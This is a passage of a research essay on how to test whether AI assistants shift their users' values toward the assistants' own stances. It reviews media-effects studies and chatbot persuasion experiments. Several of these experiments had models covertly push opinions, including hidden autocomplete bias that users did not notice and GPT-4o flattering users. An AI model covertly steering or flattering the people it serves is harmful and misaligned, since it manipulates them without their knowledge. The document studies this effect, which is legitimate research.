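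Over the same period, the *Times* ran three prominent front-page headlines on Iraq's efforts to write a constitution and one on controversies over detainees there, while the *Post* ran one on the constitution and three on detainees. Among people who said they had voted, support for the Democrat was 11.2 percentage points higher in the *Post* group than in the control group, and 7.4 points higher in the *Times* group. Both papers raised the Democratic vote, whereas the *Times* would have lowered it if readers had followed its slant. The effects on broader political opinions were small, leaned liberal in both groups, and were not statistically significant.

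Most of the effect was therefore common to both papers. It averaged 9.3 points, and each paper differed from that average by only 1.9 points. Gerber and colleagues suggest that the news itself was bad for Republicans that autumn, and that the coverage the papers shared may have mattered more than their slant. They also note that the Democratic candidate was fairly conservative, so the *Times* did not attack him heavily.

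Their remaining explanation is chance. The gap between the two groups was 3.8 points, and it needed to be 8.6 to be statistically significant. The minimum detectable effect, the smallest true gap that the study had an 80% chance of detecting, was about 12 points. The result is compatible with no difference between the papers, and also with the *Post* having moved votes 10 points further toward the Democrat than the *Times* did.

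Compared with the control group, people assigned to the *Post* were also 34 percentage points more likely to say they received it, while the increase for the *Times* was only 13 points. Some people may not have counted a free trial as receiving a newspaper. Still, a difference in outcomes between the two groups could reflect how much people read as well as what they read. A trial of assistants can avoid this uncertainty by recording use directly.

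David Broockman and Joshua Kalla got a clearer result with more exposure. They told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News, a conservative channel, and very little of its more liberal rivals CNN and MSNBC. They then looked for people willing to watch CNN for pay and randomly chose some of them to do so. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that 304 people received $15 an hour to watch CNN and 459 did not. To get paid, viewers had to pass quizzes about the programmes, and on average they answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly.

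*When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that Fox News viewers paid to watch CNN watched an average of 5.8 hours of it a week for almost four weeks in September 2020. That is about nine times the average weekly use in the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues. Three days after the payments ended, the paid viewers' opinions were closer to CNN's coverage than the control group's were. For example, they were more supportive of voting by mail and more critical of then-President Donald Trump.

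Some of these differences were large. CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) reports that the CNN viewers were 13 points less likely to expect that Black Lives Matter activists would shoot many more police officers if Joe Biden won. They were also 11 points less likely to say that it was more important for the president to contain violent protesters than to contain the coronavirus.

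Other attitudes did not change, including party identification and attitudes to race, climate change and policing, according to CJR. Ratings of Trump fell by only 3 points on a feeling thermometer, a scale of how warmly people feel toward someone, and Picot reports no effect on how people voted. The *Journal of Politics* published the study in 2025, and an online summary, *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, says that viewers learned about the topics the channels covered and became more moderate on them. Beliefs about current events shifted within a month, but attitudes closer to people's values did not, even with far more exposure than most people have to an assistant. The directional test may therefore find little movement in users' values.

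In this experiment, views followed the outlet's slant, but the researchers tested only one direction. They did not pay any CNN viewers to watch Fox, or any Fox viewers to watch a third channel. Part of the effect could have come from watching less Fox, although Truth or Fiction quotes the researchers as saying that they did not tell participants to stop watching it. A trial of assistants needs at least two that differ on the same items, so that researchers can predict opposite shifts in the two groups.

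Two months after the experiment, most participants had returned to Fox, and Lempinen reports that their opinions had almost completely reverted. We can't tell whether CNN's effect would have faded anyway or whether returning to Fox reversed it. A trial of assistants should therefore survey people again months after their free access ends and ask which assistants they have used since.

### When someone else chooses the assistant

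A trial usually ends within weeks or months, and the people in it know they are being studied. An employer may give thousands of people the same assistant for years. The employer might pick Copilot because it already buys other Microsoft software, a school might take whichever product came with a discount, and a phone maker might install one assistant as the default. If such a decision has nothing to do with the users' values, it works much like random assignment.

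Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used a decision of this kind, cable companies' choice of channel numbers, to study Fox News. American cable companies gave Fox News a low number in some places and a high one in others, and people watch channels with low numbers more. The numbers depended largely on chance timing. In the mid-1990s, many new channels arrived while cable companies were upgrading their equipment. A company often gave a new channel the next free number and then tended to leave it there to avoid confusing customers.

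The researchers first estimated that giving Fox News a lower channel number, by one standard deviation (a typical difference between places), added about 2.5 minutes of viewing a week. They then compared how people voted in places where the channel's position led them to watch more or less. They estimated that each extra 2.5 minutes a week raised the Republican presidential vote by 0.3 points among viewers who watched because of the channel's position.

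This reasoning fails if cable companies gave Fox News low numbers where people were conservative anyway. Martin and Yurukoglu checked for this in several ways:

- Fox's position was unrelated to how Republican an area had been in 1996, effectively before the channel existed.
- Places whose demographics predicted Republican votes or a large Fox audience did not have lower positions for the channel.
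- Satellite subscribers in the same postal areas saw a different, national channel list. The local cable position predicted how much Fox cable subscribers watched, but not how much satellite subscribers watched.

The satellite check is the most persuasive, because any hidden local taste for Fox should have shown up among satellite viewers too. The result itself is less secure, because when the researchers compared only places within the same county, the estimated effect was similar in size but so imprecise that the true effect could have been zero.

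They also looked at MSNBC, which adopted a more liberal slant from about 2006. If viewers follow a channel's slant, watching MSNBC should lower the Republican vote. The estimated effect was in that direction, but it was smaller than the one for Fox, and the researchers could not rule out zero. MSNBC had far fewer viewers, and its language in 2008 was still closer to the centre than Fox's. The Fox result fits the idea that viewers follow a channel's slant, but the study can't show that viewers of the two channels moved in opposite directions.

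A researcher would apply the design to assistants by listing organisations, recording which assistant each one provides and from what date, and surveying all their members before and after that date, whether or not they use the assistant. Suppose that some organisations provide assistant A and others provide B, and that employees spend an average of 0.5 hours a day with the assistant their employer provides and 0.1 hours with the other. On an item where A's distinctive stance is +10 and B's is −10, exposure in A's organisations is 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 4, and in B's it is −4. If the pull is 0.04 per hour of daily use, as in the earlier worked example, the two groups of employees should end up 8 × 0.04 = 0.32 points apart on a scale from 0 to 100.

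That is a small difference, and the number of organisations limits the study's precision more than the number of employees does. If the staff of each organisation share a random shift, with a standard deviation of 1 point across organisations, the researcher needs about 150 organisations with each assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference on a single item. This assumes the researcher surveys enough people in each organisation for individual differences to average out. Using many items would reduce the number of organisations needed, but only if the shared shifts differ from item to item.

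The design needs two assumptions. An organisation's choice of assistant must be unrelated to how its members' values would have changed anyway, which is doubtful if a campaigning charity picks an assistant for its reputation. The choice must also affect values only through the assistant, which is doubtful if the new software came with a reorganisation and layoffs. A researcher can check whether values in A's and B's organisations were moving in parallel before the assistants arrived. Staff whose jobs don't allow them to use AI could serve the same purpose as the satellite viewers. If their values move toward A's positions too, something else about A's organisations is responsible.

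Records of who had access also need checking. An influential earlier study compared the 2000 election results of towns with and without Fox News on cable. Martin and Yurukoglu found that nearly 40% of the places it had counted as lacking the channel actually had it. A company's list of licensed software could be just as misleading if half the staff use a different assistant on their phones.

Even a successful study would apply only to people whose use depends on what their organisation provides. An employer's choice of Copilot would hardly affect someone who pays for her own Claude subscription and uses it all day. People may also use a work assistant mostly for code and spreadsheets, which gives it few chances to influence their values. Studies in schools might be more informative, since students discuss history, ethics and politics as part of their work.

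### When the assistant changes and its users stay

A company can also change an assistant's stance after people have chosen it, by replacing the model or editing its instructions. If the assistant influences its users' values, those values should then start to move toward the new stance.

Ladd and Lenz (2009), in *Exploiting a Rare Communication Shift to Document the Persuasive Power of the News Media*, studied a similar case in which four British newspapers endorsed the Labour Party before the 1997 general election, although none had recently supported it. The largest, *The Sun*, had strongly backed the Conservatives in 1992. Its owner, Rupert Murdoch, reportedly ordered the change, partly because Labour's leader, Tony Blair, had made concessions on policy. The papers did not leak their endorsements in advance, so readers could hardly have chosen them for their new politics.

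The researchers used a survey that had interviewed the same people in 1992, 1994, 1995 and 1996, and again after the election. They counted people as readers of a switching paper if they had read one in 1996, before the papers switched. Labour was gaining support across the country, so a rise among *Sun* readers would not by itself have shown that the paper had persuaded them. The researchers therefore compared the change in support for Labour among the 211 readers of switching papers with the change among 1,382 people who read other papers or none. Support rose more among readers of the switching papers, which suggested that the papers had persuaded between 10% and 25% of their readers to vote Labour, depending on the statistical method.

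As checks, Ladd and Lenz matched readers with similar non-readers, used what people had read in 1992 in case some readers had sensed the change coming, and looked separately at people who had reported reading a switching paper in every earlier interview. They also used the earlier interviews for placebo tests, which look for an effect before the papers switched. These tests should have shown whether readers of the switching papers were already moving toward Labour faster than others.

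An earlier study of *The Sun*'s switch found no association between reading the paper and changing one's vote, but its first interviews came after the switch. *The Sun* announced the switch on the second day of the official campaign, and the interviews took place two to four weeks into it. Readers whom the paper persuaded quickly would already have counted as Labour supporters in those interviews.

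Of the 211 readers, 159 read *The Sun*, so the result depends largely on one paper's audience. The numbers are also small, since 10% to 25% of 211 is only 21 to 53 people. All four papers moved toward the party that was winning, and if their readers were more responsive to the national mood in 1997 than in earlier years, the placebo tests would not have detected it.

For assistants, the researcher measures stances before and after the change, and surveys users at least three times: well before it, just before it, and some time after it. Users of assistants that did not change serve as the comparison group. If the two periods are equally long and each person's dose stays the same, the earlier model gives

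(change after the release) − (change before it) = c_j + γ·T_i·(d_new − d_old) + error

Here d_old and d_new are the distinctive stances of the user's assistant on item j before and after the release, and c_j is the change of pace shared by all users with the same dose. Any steady drift in a person's views appears in both periods and cancels out. This includes selection in which people whose views are already drifting steadily pick an assistant that suits them.

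This protection makes the estimate less precise. The calculation uses the middle survey twice, so random errors in people's answers contribute three times as much variance as they do to a simple before-and-after change. If such errors are the main source of noise, the study needs about three times as many people for the same precision.

The prediction is clearest when an assistant's stance reverses. Suppose A's stance on one item is 70 from January to July and 30 from July to December, while B's stays at 50. If heavy users close 10% of the gap in each half-year, as measured by the slope in the worked example, A's users should rise about 2 points relative to B's users in the first half of the year and fall back by about the same amount in the second. Other explanations predict different patterns.

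| Why A's users moved | Gap between A's and B's users in January | July | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pulled them toward its stance | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| They were already moving steadily upward | 0 | +2 | +4 |
| One event in the spring affected A's users more | 0 | +2 | +2 |

Selection could produce the top row only if the kind of people who chose A drifted upward until July and then reversed when A did. Repeated reversals make such coincidences less likely. If users were equally likely to move in either direction each time, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of their matching four changes in a row. Repeated reversals also help with the shortage of assistants, because each change allows another test of the prediction on the same few groups of users.

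The prediction is weaker if a company only removes a stance. Suppose assistant A moved from 70 to 50 in July and stayed there. The gap between A's and B's users would stop growing, but it would close only if the earlier influence faded. An event whose effect ended in July would produce the same pattern.

Selection can return if people leave when their assistant changes. If A moves from 70 to 30, users who liked its old position might switch to another product, leaving behind those who are happy with the new one. The researcher should therefore follow everyone who used A before the change, including those who left, as Ladd and Lenz did with readers. If the company changed A in response to its users' complaints, their views may have shifted before the assistant did.

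A new model usually differs from the old one in many ways. Similarly, Ladd and Lenz could not separate the effect of an endorsement from that of the friendlier news coverage that came with it. Researchers who study assistants have an advantage, because a new version will probably score higher than the old one on some items, lower on others, and the same on the rest. A warmer tone or longer answers might change users' values, but it's hard to see why they would change them in that pattern.

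### Version changes that researchers could use

In one documented change, the support for legal abortion that Grok expressed to strongly liberal users in Timoneda's conversations fell sharply between February and July 2026. If users' values move toward their assistant's positions, strongly liberal Grok users should become less supportive of legal abortion after the change, compared with both liberal users of other assistants and conservative Grok users.

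It would be difficult to test. A national panel of 5,000 American adults would include about 250 weekly Grok users, only some of them strongly liberal. Fewer still would discuss abortion, and Grok 4.3 usually refused to take a position on it. The two measurements are also five months apart, so the researcher would need to find out when the stance changed. Grok's answers can depend on what it finds online, so a change in search settings could shift its stances even if the model stayed the same.

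ChatGPT has many more users, and OpenAI scheduled the retirement of GPT-5.5 from it for October 2026. This is a good starting point for the design because individual users don't set the date. But unlike the British newspapers' endorsements, a scheduled retirement gives people time to switch early. Researchers also need a survey of users and a measurement of GPT-5.5's stances inside ChatGPT, both from before the retirement. If OpenAI keeps the model available to software developers, researchers could still test it later, but this would only partly make up for a missing measurement because ChatGPT may give the model different instructions.

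The old and new models may have the same stances, as GPT-4o and GPT-5 did on the political issues that Alali and colleagues tested. Such a release can still serve as a placebo. If ChatGPT users' values changed direction after it, the researcher would know that something other than a change in the assistant's stances can cause a shift like that.

Conversation logs let researchers study past releases for which nobody ran a survey. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu and colleagues examined logs of real GPT use and reported sudden, sustained drops in diversity after new versions came out. The drops are consistent with a new version influencing its users, but conversations could become more alike without moving toward the new model's positions. A release can also attract new users with different tasks. Logs of GPT use include no users of other companies' assistants for comparison, and what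 people type may not reflect what they value. To test for movement toward the new model's positions, a researcher would have to measure how the old and new versions differ on particular items, then check whether people who used both began to express views closer to the new version's.

### Trials that could carry the test

Several randomised trials of chatbots have run over days or weeks, but they varied features other than the chatbot's stance. Fang and colleagues varied voice and type of conversation in a four-week trial of one product. *Tailored to you* describes a trial by Kirk and colleagues that varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged a relationship with its user, and measured attachment and wellbeing.

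The trial in *Tailored to you* would be the easiest to adapt. Its 992 participants talked with a model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a model with access to their earlier conversations, a model given a summary of their survey answers, or a model with no information about them. They also assigned each day's topic, such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship. The fixed schedule and assigned topics gave everyone similar exposure and ensured that the subjects of interest came up, which a study of ordinary use can't guarantee.

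To run the directional test, a researcher could keep the schedule and topics but replace the three forms of personalisation with three or more assistants that give different advice. Participants would answer the same dilemmas before the first session, after the last, and some months later. The original study's rule of excluding anyone who missed a session would have to change, since it could distort the comparison if more people quit one assistant because they disliked its advice. The five sessions also total just over an hour and a half, compared with over 20 hours of CNN in the television experiment.

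Oh has proposed but not yet run a much longer study in *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* It would recruit 600 to 900 adults and randomly divide them into three groups for six months. One group would get free access to a language model and use it however they liked. Another would get the same model, instructed to present several perspectives and avoid endorsing any one. The control group would get no access to it. Participants would report their positions on eight to ten areas of policy at the start, after three months and after six, and the researchers would record the topics of their conversations but not the text.

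The plan lists problems any such trial would face. People may not use the assistant they receive, the control group may use other AI tools, and participants who already have a favourite assistant may behave differently with one a researcher gives them. Six months may also be too short for attitudes to settle, and any changes may reverse afterwards.

As planned, the study could show whether access to one model changes political attitudes, and whether instructions to be balanced alter the effect. It couldn't show whether attitudes move toward the model's own positions, because all participants with access would use the same model and the plan doesn't include measuring its positions. Adding a second assistant with different positions would fix this, but the sample would probably be too small. With 200 to 300 people in each group, the minimum detectable effect between two groups is 0.23 to 0.28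 standard deviations, even if nobody drops out.

The estimated gap in individualism between Claude and Gemini users, given earlier, was only 0.11 points on a five-point scale. If changes in people's answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, a trial would need about 1,300 people per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. It would need fewer if it averaged several questions about the same value or compared assistants that differ more.

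## Experiments that gave an assistant a stance

Products such as Claude and Gemini differ so little in their positions that a trial would need thousands of people to detect the effect of that difference. Researchers can create a larger difference by instructing a model to favour one side of a question and randomly assigning people to different versions. Several teams have run such experiments since 2023. Participants' views generally moved toward the stance of the version they used, but nearly all the studies measured those views within minutes of the conversation.

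### The first experiments

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others used a writing assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Half of these people got an assistant with hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society, and the other half got one instructed to argue that it is bad. The task took about six minutes.

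In a survey straight afterwards, 45% of people whose assistant had favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. On average, the favourable assistant moved survey answers by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one moved them by 0.19 in the other direction. The posts differed more, by about 0.5 standard deviations from those of people who had written alone. People had evidently accepted some of the assistant's sentences without adopting the opinions in them, so judging their views from the posts would have overestimated the change.

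Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask participants for their views beforehand, in case people felt bound by their first answer. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair without that question. After the task, they asked participants what they had thought before it, and these recollections had also shifted toward the assistant's stance, by 14% of a standard deviation. Long-time users' recollections of what they valued before they had an assistant may therefore also be unreliable.

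Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested assistants with a general political lean. They assigned 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing spare funds among four services and discussed their plan with the model. Conversations averaged five exchanges. Democrats who talked with the conservative model cut education's share of the funds by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

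The other task covered obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, and its results were more mixed. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats moved toward the position of whichever model they used. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative model lowered support in both parties, but the liberal model raised it no more than the neutral model did, because the neutral model also moved both parties in a liberal direction. This neutral model had refused to take a position on 76% of the statements in a standard political test, so a model can apparently change people's views on a subject even when it rarely answers direct questions about politics.

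Both studies used models that are now old, and neither checked whether the effects lasted. They mainly showed that a stance set by researchers could move opinions in either direction.

### A lean that changes from topic to topic

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several researchers from the GPT-3 study, published two more writing experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. On a five-point scale, those whose assistant favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions shifted. Another group read a list of the same arguments before writing without help, and their views moved less.

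The second experiment is closer to the directional test. The researchers recorded the views of 1,097 people weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now built on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some of these topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued with an argument that the death penalty should be illegal. People who used the assistant moved from their earlier answers toward its lean, while those who wrote alone did not. Dolan reports the direction of these shifts but not their size.

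An assistant that leans liberal on some topics and conservative on others provides a stronger test, because fewer other things can make users' movement match its stances. Suppose an assistant is one point more liberal than average on four topics, and its users become 0.2 points more liberal on everything for some unrelated reason. The slope of their movement on the assistant's distinctive stances is 0.2, which looks like influence. If the assistant is instead one point more liberal on two of the topics and one point more conservative on the other two, the same drift matches its lean on two topics and runs against it on two, so the slope is zero. To get a slope of 0.2, its users would have to become more liberal on the first pair of topics and more conservative on the second.

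Random assignment rules out selection, but if an assistant leans liberal in general and its users become more liberal, there is still some doubt about the cause. Discussing politics with any model may make people more liberal, as seems to have happened with the neutral model in the study by Fisher and colleagues. People may also notice that the assistant sounds liberal and give liberal answers to every question. Neither effect would make people more conservative on topics where the assistant leaned conservative.

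Each participant wrote about only one topic, so nobody had the chance to move left on one question and right on another. The assistant also took the same side on a given topic for everyone, so the topics on which it leaned conservative may themselves have made people more conservative as they wrote with AI. A better design would give each person several topics and choose the assistant's side on each one at random.

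Most participants didn't realise the suggestions were biased. According to Science News, about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Dolan reports that neither step reduced the shift. So a study of ordinary users can't rely on asking them whether their assistant has influenced them.

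### A push that always led to the middle

One small experiment did check whether the change lasted. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Yue Teng and four colleagues asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight events were, from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four events, the chatbot discussed the event and tried to change the participant's rating without saying so. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Participants rated each event again after the conversation, and 47 of them rated the events a third time about two weeks later.

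When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 two weeks later. The second result comes from only 26 people, because many participants had given no rating low enough for the chatbot to raise.

However, the chatbot argued for a lower rating if the participant's own rating was above 5 and for a higher one if it was below 5, so it always pushed toward the middle of the scale. Regression to the mean would move ratings the same way even if nobody had argued about the events.

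The average rating of the four control events hardly moved, but high ratings that fell and low ratings that rose could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues therefore split the control events into those that people had first rated above 5 and those they had rated below 5. Right after the conversations, neither set had changed significantly, whereas the ratings that the chatbot had tried to change had moved. This is good evidence that the immediate effect was not just ratings drifting toward the middle. Part of the effect could still have come from thinking about the event for five minutes, because the control conversations never mentioned the event.

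The evidence against regression to the mean is weaker for the two-week result. By then, the high control ratings had fallen significantly (p = 0.005) and the low ones had risen slightly, but not significantly. The ratings that the chatbot had changed stayed roughly the same. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted independently of regression to the mean, but the control ratings could also have been catching up with the persuaded ones. Neither of these analyses compares the total change from first rating to last for persuaded and control events that started equally high, which would settle the question.

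A rough calculation shows how much regression to the mean could explain. It assumes that the average first rating is about 6 and that two ratings of the same event, two weeks apart, correlate at 0.5. Without any persuasion, ratings that averaged 7.48 would then fall to 6.74, and ratings that averaged 3.19 would rise to 4.60. The actual averages after two weeks were 6.81 and 4.67. If people's ratings are more stable than assumed, regression explains less of the change. Still, the study is weak evidence that the change in moral judgement lasted.

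The chatbot also had little lasting effect on how much punishment participants thought each wrongdoer deserved. Two weeks later, these ratings no longer differed overall between persuaded and control events. Someone whose underlying values had changed would probably have changed their answers to both of these closely related questions.

The chatbot's direction was random only for ratings of exactly 5. Randomizing it for every rating would have solved the problem, because regression to the mean would then have affected both directions equally, and the difference between them would have measured the chatbot's influence.

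### Holding a stance without trying to persuade

In many persuasion experiments, including the large ones on elections, researchers tell the model to persuade people. These experiments show what deliberate persuasion can do, but companies don't normally give their assistants such instructions. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, came closer to everyday use. They told GPT-4o to maintain a position if it was tenable, but not to persuade anyone.

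In one experiment, 616 people in the UK rated feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most then had a spoken conversation with an AI model, which lasted about ten minutes on average. Some spoke with a model assigned the position that feminism had not gone far enough, others with one assigned the position that it had gone too far, and others with one assigned no position. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views. Everyone then answered the question again.

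Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points toward "not far enough" when the model was assigned that position, and 0.38 points toward "too far" when it was assigned that one. With no assigned position, the model moved people 0.37 points toward "not far enough".

These results can be split in the same way as those for commercial assistants. The two assigned stances moved people by −0.96 and +0.38, an average of −0.29. The part that depended on the stance was 0.67 points, the distance of each group from that average. The shared part of −0.29 is close to the −0.37 that the model produced with no assigned stance. A researcher who had tested only the "not far enough" version would have attributed all 0.96 points to the stance, although about a third of the shift seems to have come from just talking with GPT-4o about feminism.

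GPT-4o also argued less skillfully that feminism had gone too far than that it had not gone far enough. Frantzi and colleagues had another AI model code the conversations, after checking its coding against their own. When GPT-4o argued "too far", it hedged in 89% of conversations and changed the subject in 55%. In the other two versions, it hedged in 56% to 66% and changed the subject in 21% to 27%. It engaged with the reasons of 24.5% of the users who disagreed with "too far" and 82.7% of those who disagreed with "not far enough".

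This complicates the model of an assistant's pull, which assumes that an assistant closes the same fraction of the gap on every item. Two assistants may be equally far from the average on a question, but one may defend its position much better. If so, γ averages over strong and weak arguments, and a match could depend heavily on a few items where an assistant argues its position well.

GPT-4o praised users or softened its disagreement in 87% to 98% of conversations, depending on the version. Users it treated this way felt that it agreed with them more and found it more persuasive, but their opinions did not change more. The researchers didn't assign this flattery at random, so the result is only a correlation. It still suggests that an assistant can sound agreeable while moving users toward a position they don't hold, so researchers looking for mirroring should code the assistant's position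 rather than its tone.

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) found a smaller shift with a newer model and more topics. The researchers randomly assigned 1,000 people in the UK to a version of GPT-5 that argued for or against one of five proposals, such as higher taxes on the rich or quotas for women in leadership. After a three- to five-minute conversation, people had moved about 0.2 points toward the assigned side on a five-point scale, so those who heard opposite sides ended up about 0.4 points apart. Because the assignment was random, regression to the mean and any general effect of talking with GPT-5 should largely cancel out when the two sides are compared.

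People who had disagreed with the model moved more than people who had agreed with it. This difference is harder to interpret because regression to the mean would also produce it. Eder and colleagues had no group without a persuasive model, so they couldn't subtract this effect. Frantzi and colleagues could, and in two of their three versions people who disagreed with the model still moved more. Eder and colleagues' participants also rated models that shared their opinion as more persuasive, although those models had moved them less.

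*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a much smaller study, set the chatbot's stance relative to each person's view. After talking with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, 59% of people changed their opinion, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 33% for one that always agreed. The study had only 83 participants, and the difference between the disagreeing and agreeing chatbots was not statistically significant.

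Not every experiment found that people moved toward the chatbot's position. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports backfire, in which people move away from the position the chatbot argues for. In this small exploratory experiment, chatbots built on GPT-4 Turbo appealed to values in conversations about public spending. The experiment covered only one topic, with one conversation per person, so it doesn't outweigh the larger experiments.

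### How much applies to ordinary use

The experiments are good evidence that an assistant's stance can move its user's opinion over a few minutes, which is the first step in the causal explanation behind the directional test. In the larger experiments, users moved toward the assigned stance with models from GPT-3 to GPT-5, on about a dozen topics, and in writing, typed chat and speech. Hardly any of these results depend on people having chosen the assistant or the topic.

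The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over, because the researchers gave the assistants stronger and steadier stances than commercial products have. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made GPT-3 lean strongly to one side. In early trials, its suggestions began to follow people who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers repeated the hidden instruction throughout the text. In the final version, 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported the assigned side. When Eder and colleagues tested the model with simulated users, an AI judge correctly identified its side in all 50 conversations. A commercial assistant might have refused to take a side or adjusted its answer to the user.

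We can estimate how much real products would move their users apart by assuming that movement is proportional to the gap between the assistants' stances. In the voice experiment, people who heard opposite positions ended up 1.34 points apart on a 0-to-10 scale. If the two versions of the assistant expressed views 8 points apart, the difference between users was about 17% of the difference between the versions. Claude and Gemini differ by 0.43 points on individualist advice, so the same proportion would leave their users about 0.07 points apart. Detecting that would take roughly 3,000 people per assistant if individual changes have a standard deviation of 1 point. Some products may hardly differ in their influence, like the six models that Hewitt and colleagues tested without assigning them a side.

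The researchers also chose topics on which people could easily change their minds. Jakesch and colleagues avoided questions on which people might have entrenched views, and Fisher and colleagues picked topics that most people knew little about. Teng and colleagues selected events that people in an earlier test had rated near the middle of the scale. Someone who has barely heard of covenant marriage may change their view of it after five exchanges, but that is weak evidence that they would come to care less about tradition. In the television experiment, even weeks of watching CNN did not change attitudes of that kind.

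These experiments differ from ordinary use most in duration. Each person had roughly the same short exposure, so the results can't show whether movement grows with more exposure, which is what γ measures. A year of daily conversations might add up to a large change, or each small shift might fade before the next conversation. Longer trials are feasible. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked with ChatGPT every day for four weeks, although the researchers did not vary the model's stance. A trial of that length could measure how the pull changes with use if it gave people assistants with opposite stances and assigned some of them to talk every day and others once a week.

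## Experiments that compared commercial assistants

The directional test concerns the leanings that companies' models already have, rather than positions that researchers assign to them. Two experiments randomly assigned people to models from several companies without changing the models' views. In both, conversations shifted people's answers, but neither found that the choice of model made a difference.

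### Six models and 65 policy proposals

Hewitt and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout. Their 65 proposals covered six topics in US politics, such as taxes, voting rules and emissions targets, and six topics about how chatbots should behave, such as whether they should seem human. Each of the 4,088 participants got one topic and one model at random.

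The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. The researchers asked people to treat the model as a discussion partner, and their only instruction to the model was to keep its name and company secret. This prevented people's opinions of a company from affecting the results. However, the models ran without the standing instructions that companies give them in their own apps, so they may have behaved differently than they do there.

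Hewitt and colleagues compared the models using a multivariate analysis of variance for each topic. This tests whether the average changes on a topic's proposals differ among the six groups by more than chance would explain. Only emissions targets gave a significant result (p = 0.01), and it was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Even if the models all had the same effect, at least one of twelve independent tests would give a p-value of 0.01 or lower about 11% of the time.

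Participants found DeepSeek V3.1 accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most measures. These ratings had little apparent connection with how far each model shifted participants' views. Hewitt and colleagues note that earlier research found similar political leanings across models, as did several of the audits described above.

The experiment could have missed moderate differences between models, because only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. If the changes follow a bell curve centred near zero, the average change of 0.94 points on the political questions, given earlier, implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect between two models on one proposal is then about 0.7 points. If two models' positions were 2 points apart and users moved 17% of the way toward them,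 as users did in the voice experiment by Frantzi and colleagues, the two groups would end up only 0.34 points apart.

The analysis of variance also tested for any difference between the groups, whereas the directional test looks for one predicted pattern. With six models and five proposals, the groups can differ in 25 independent ways, and the analysis of variance doesn't prioritise any of them. It also tests each topic separately. If Grok's users moved slightly toward Grok's positions on all twelve topics, each of the twelve tests could fail to detect the shift, even if the combined evidence was strong.

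After the policy conversations, the standard deviation of answers to the political questions rose by 0.11 points. This wider spread of opinions could be a sign of mirroring, but the increase was not significantly larger than among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.07).

### Three assistants as thinking partners

Rahman and colleagues measured values directly, in three rounds with 200 American adults. In each round, participants read a real dilemma from Reddit, wrote advice for the person facing it, and answered a third of the values questionnaire. In one dilemma, taking a better-paid job would mean leaving a city that the person and their partner liked. In another, an 18-year-old wanted to become a personal trainer while his stepfather wanted him to study law. All three dilemmas set personal interests against obligations to other people.

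In the second round, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with an AI model before writing their advice. Fifty talked with GPT-5.4, fifty with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fifty with Gemini 3 Flash, and none of them knew which model they were using. The remaining fifty participants read a fixed text that combined what the same three models had written about the dilemma. Nobody used AI in the third round.

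The questionnaire describes people with various goals, and participants rated how similar each one was to them, from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues grouped the answers into four broad values:

- openness to change (OC), which includes independence and new experiences
- self-enhancement (SE), which includes success and power
- conservation (CO), which includes security and tradition
- self-transcendence (ST), which includes concern for other people and for nature

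After subtracting each person's average rating, they calculated a score for personal focus:

(4 × OC + 3 × SE) / 7 − (5 × CO + 5 × ST) / 10

Each item group's weight is the number of items in it. A positive score means someone prioritizes personal goals over social ones. All three chat groups moved toward personal focus compared with the people who read the fixed text.

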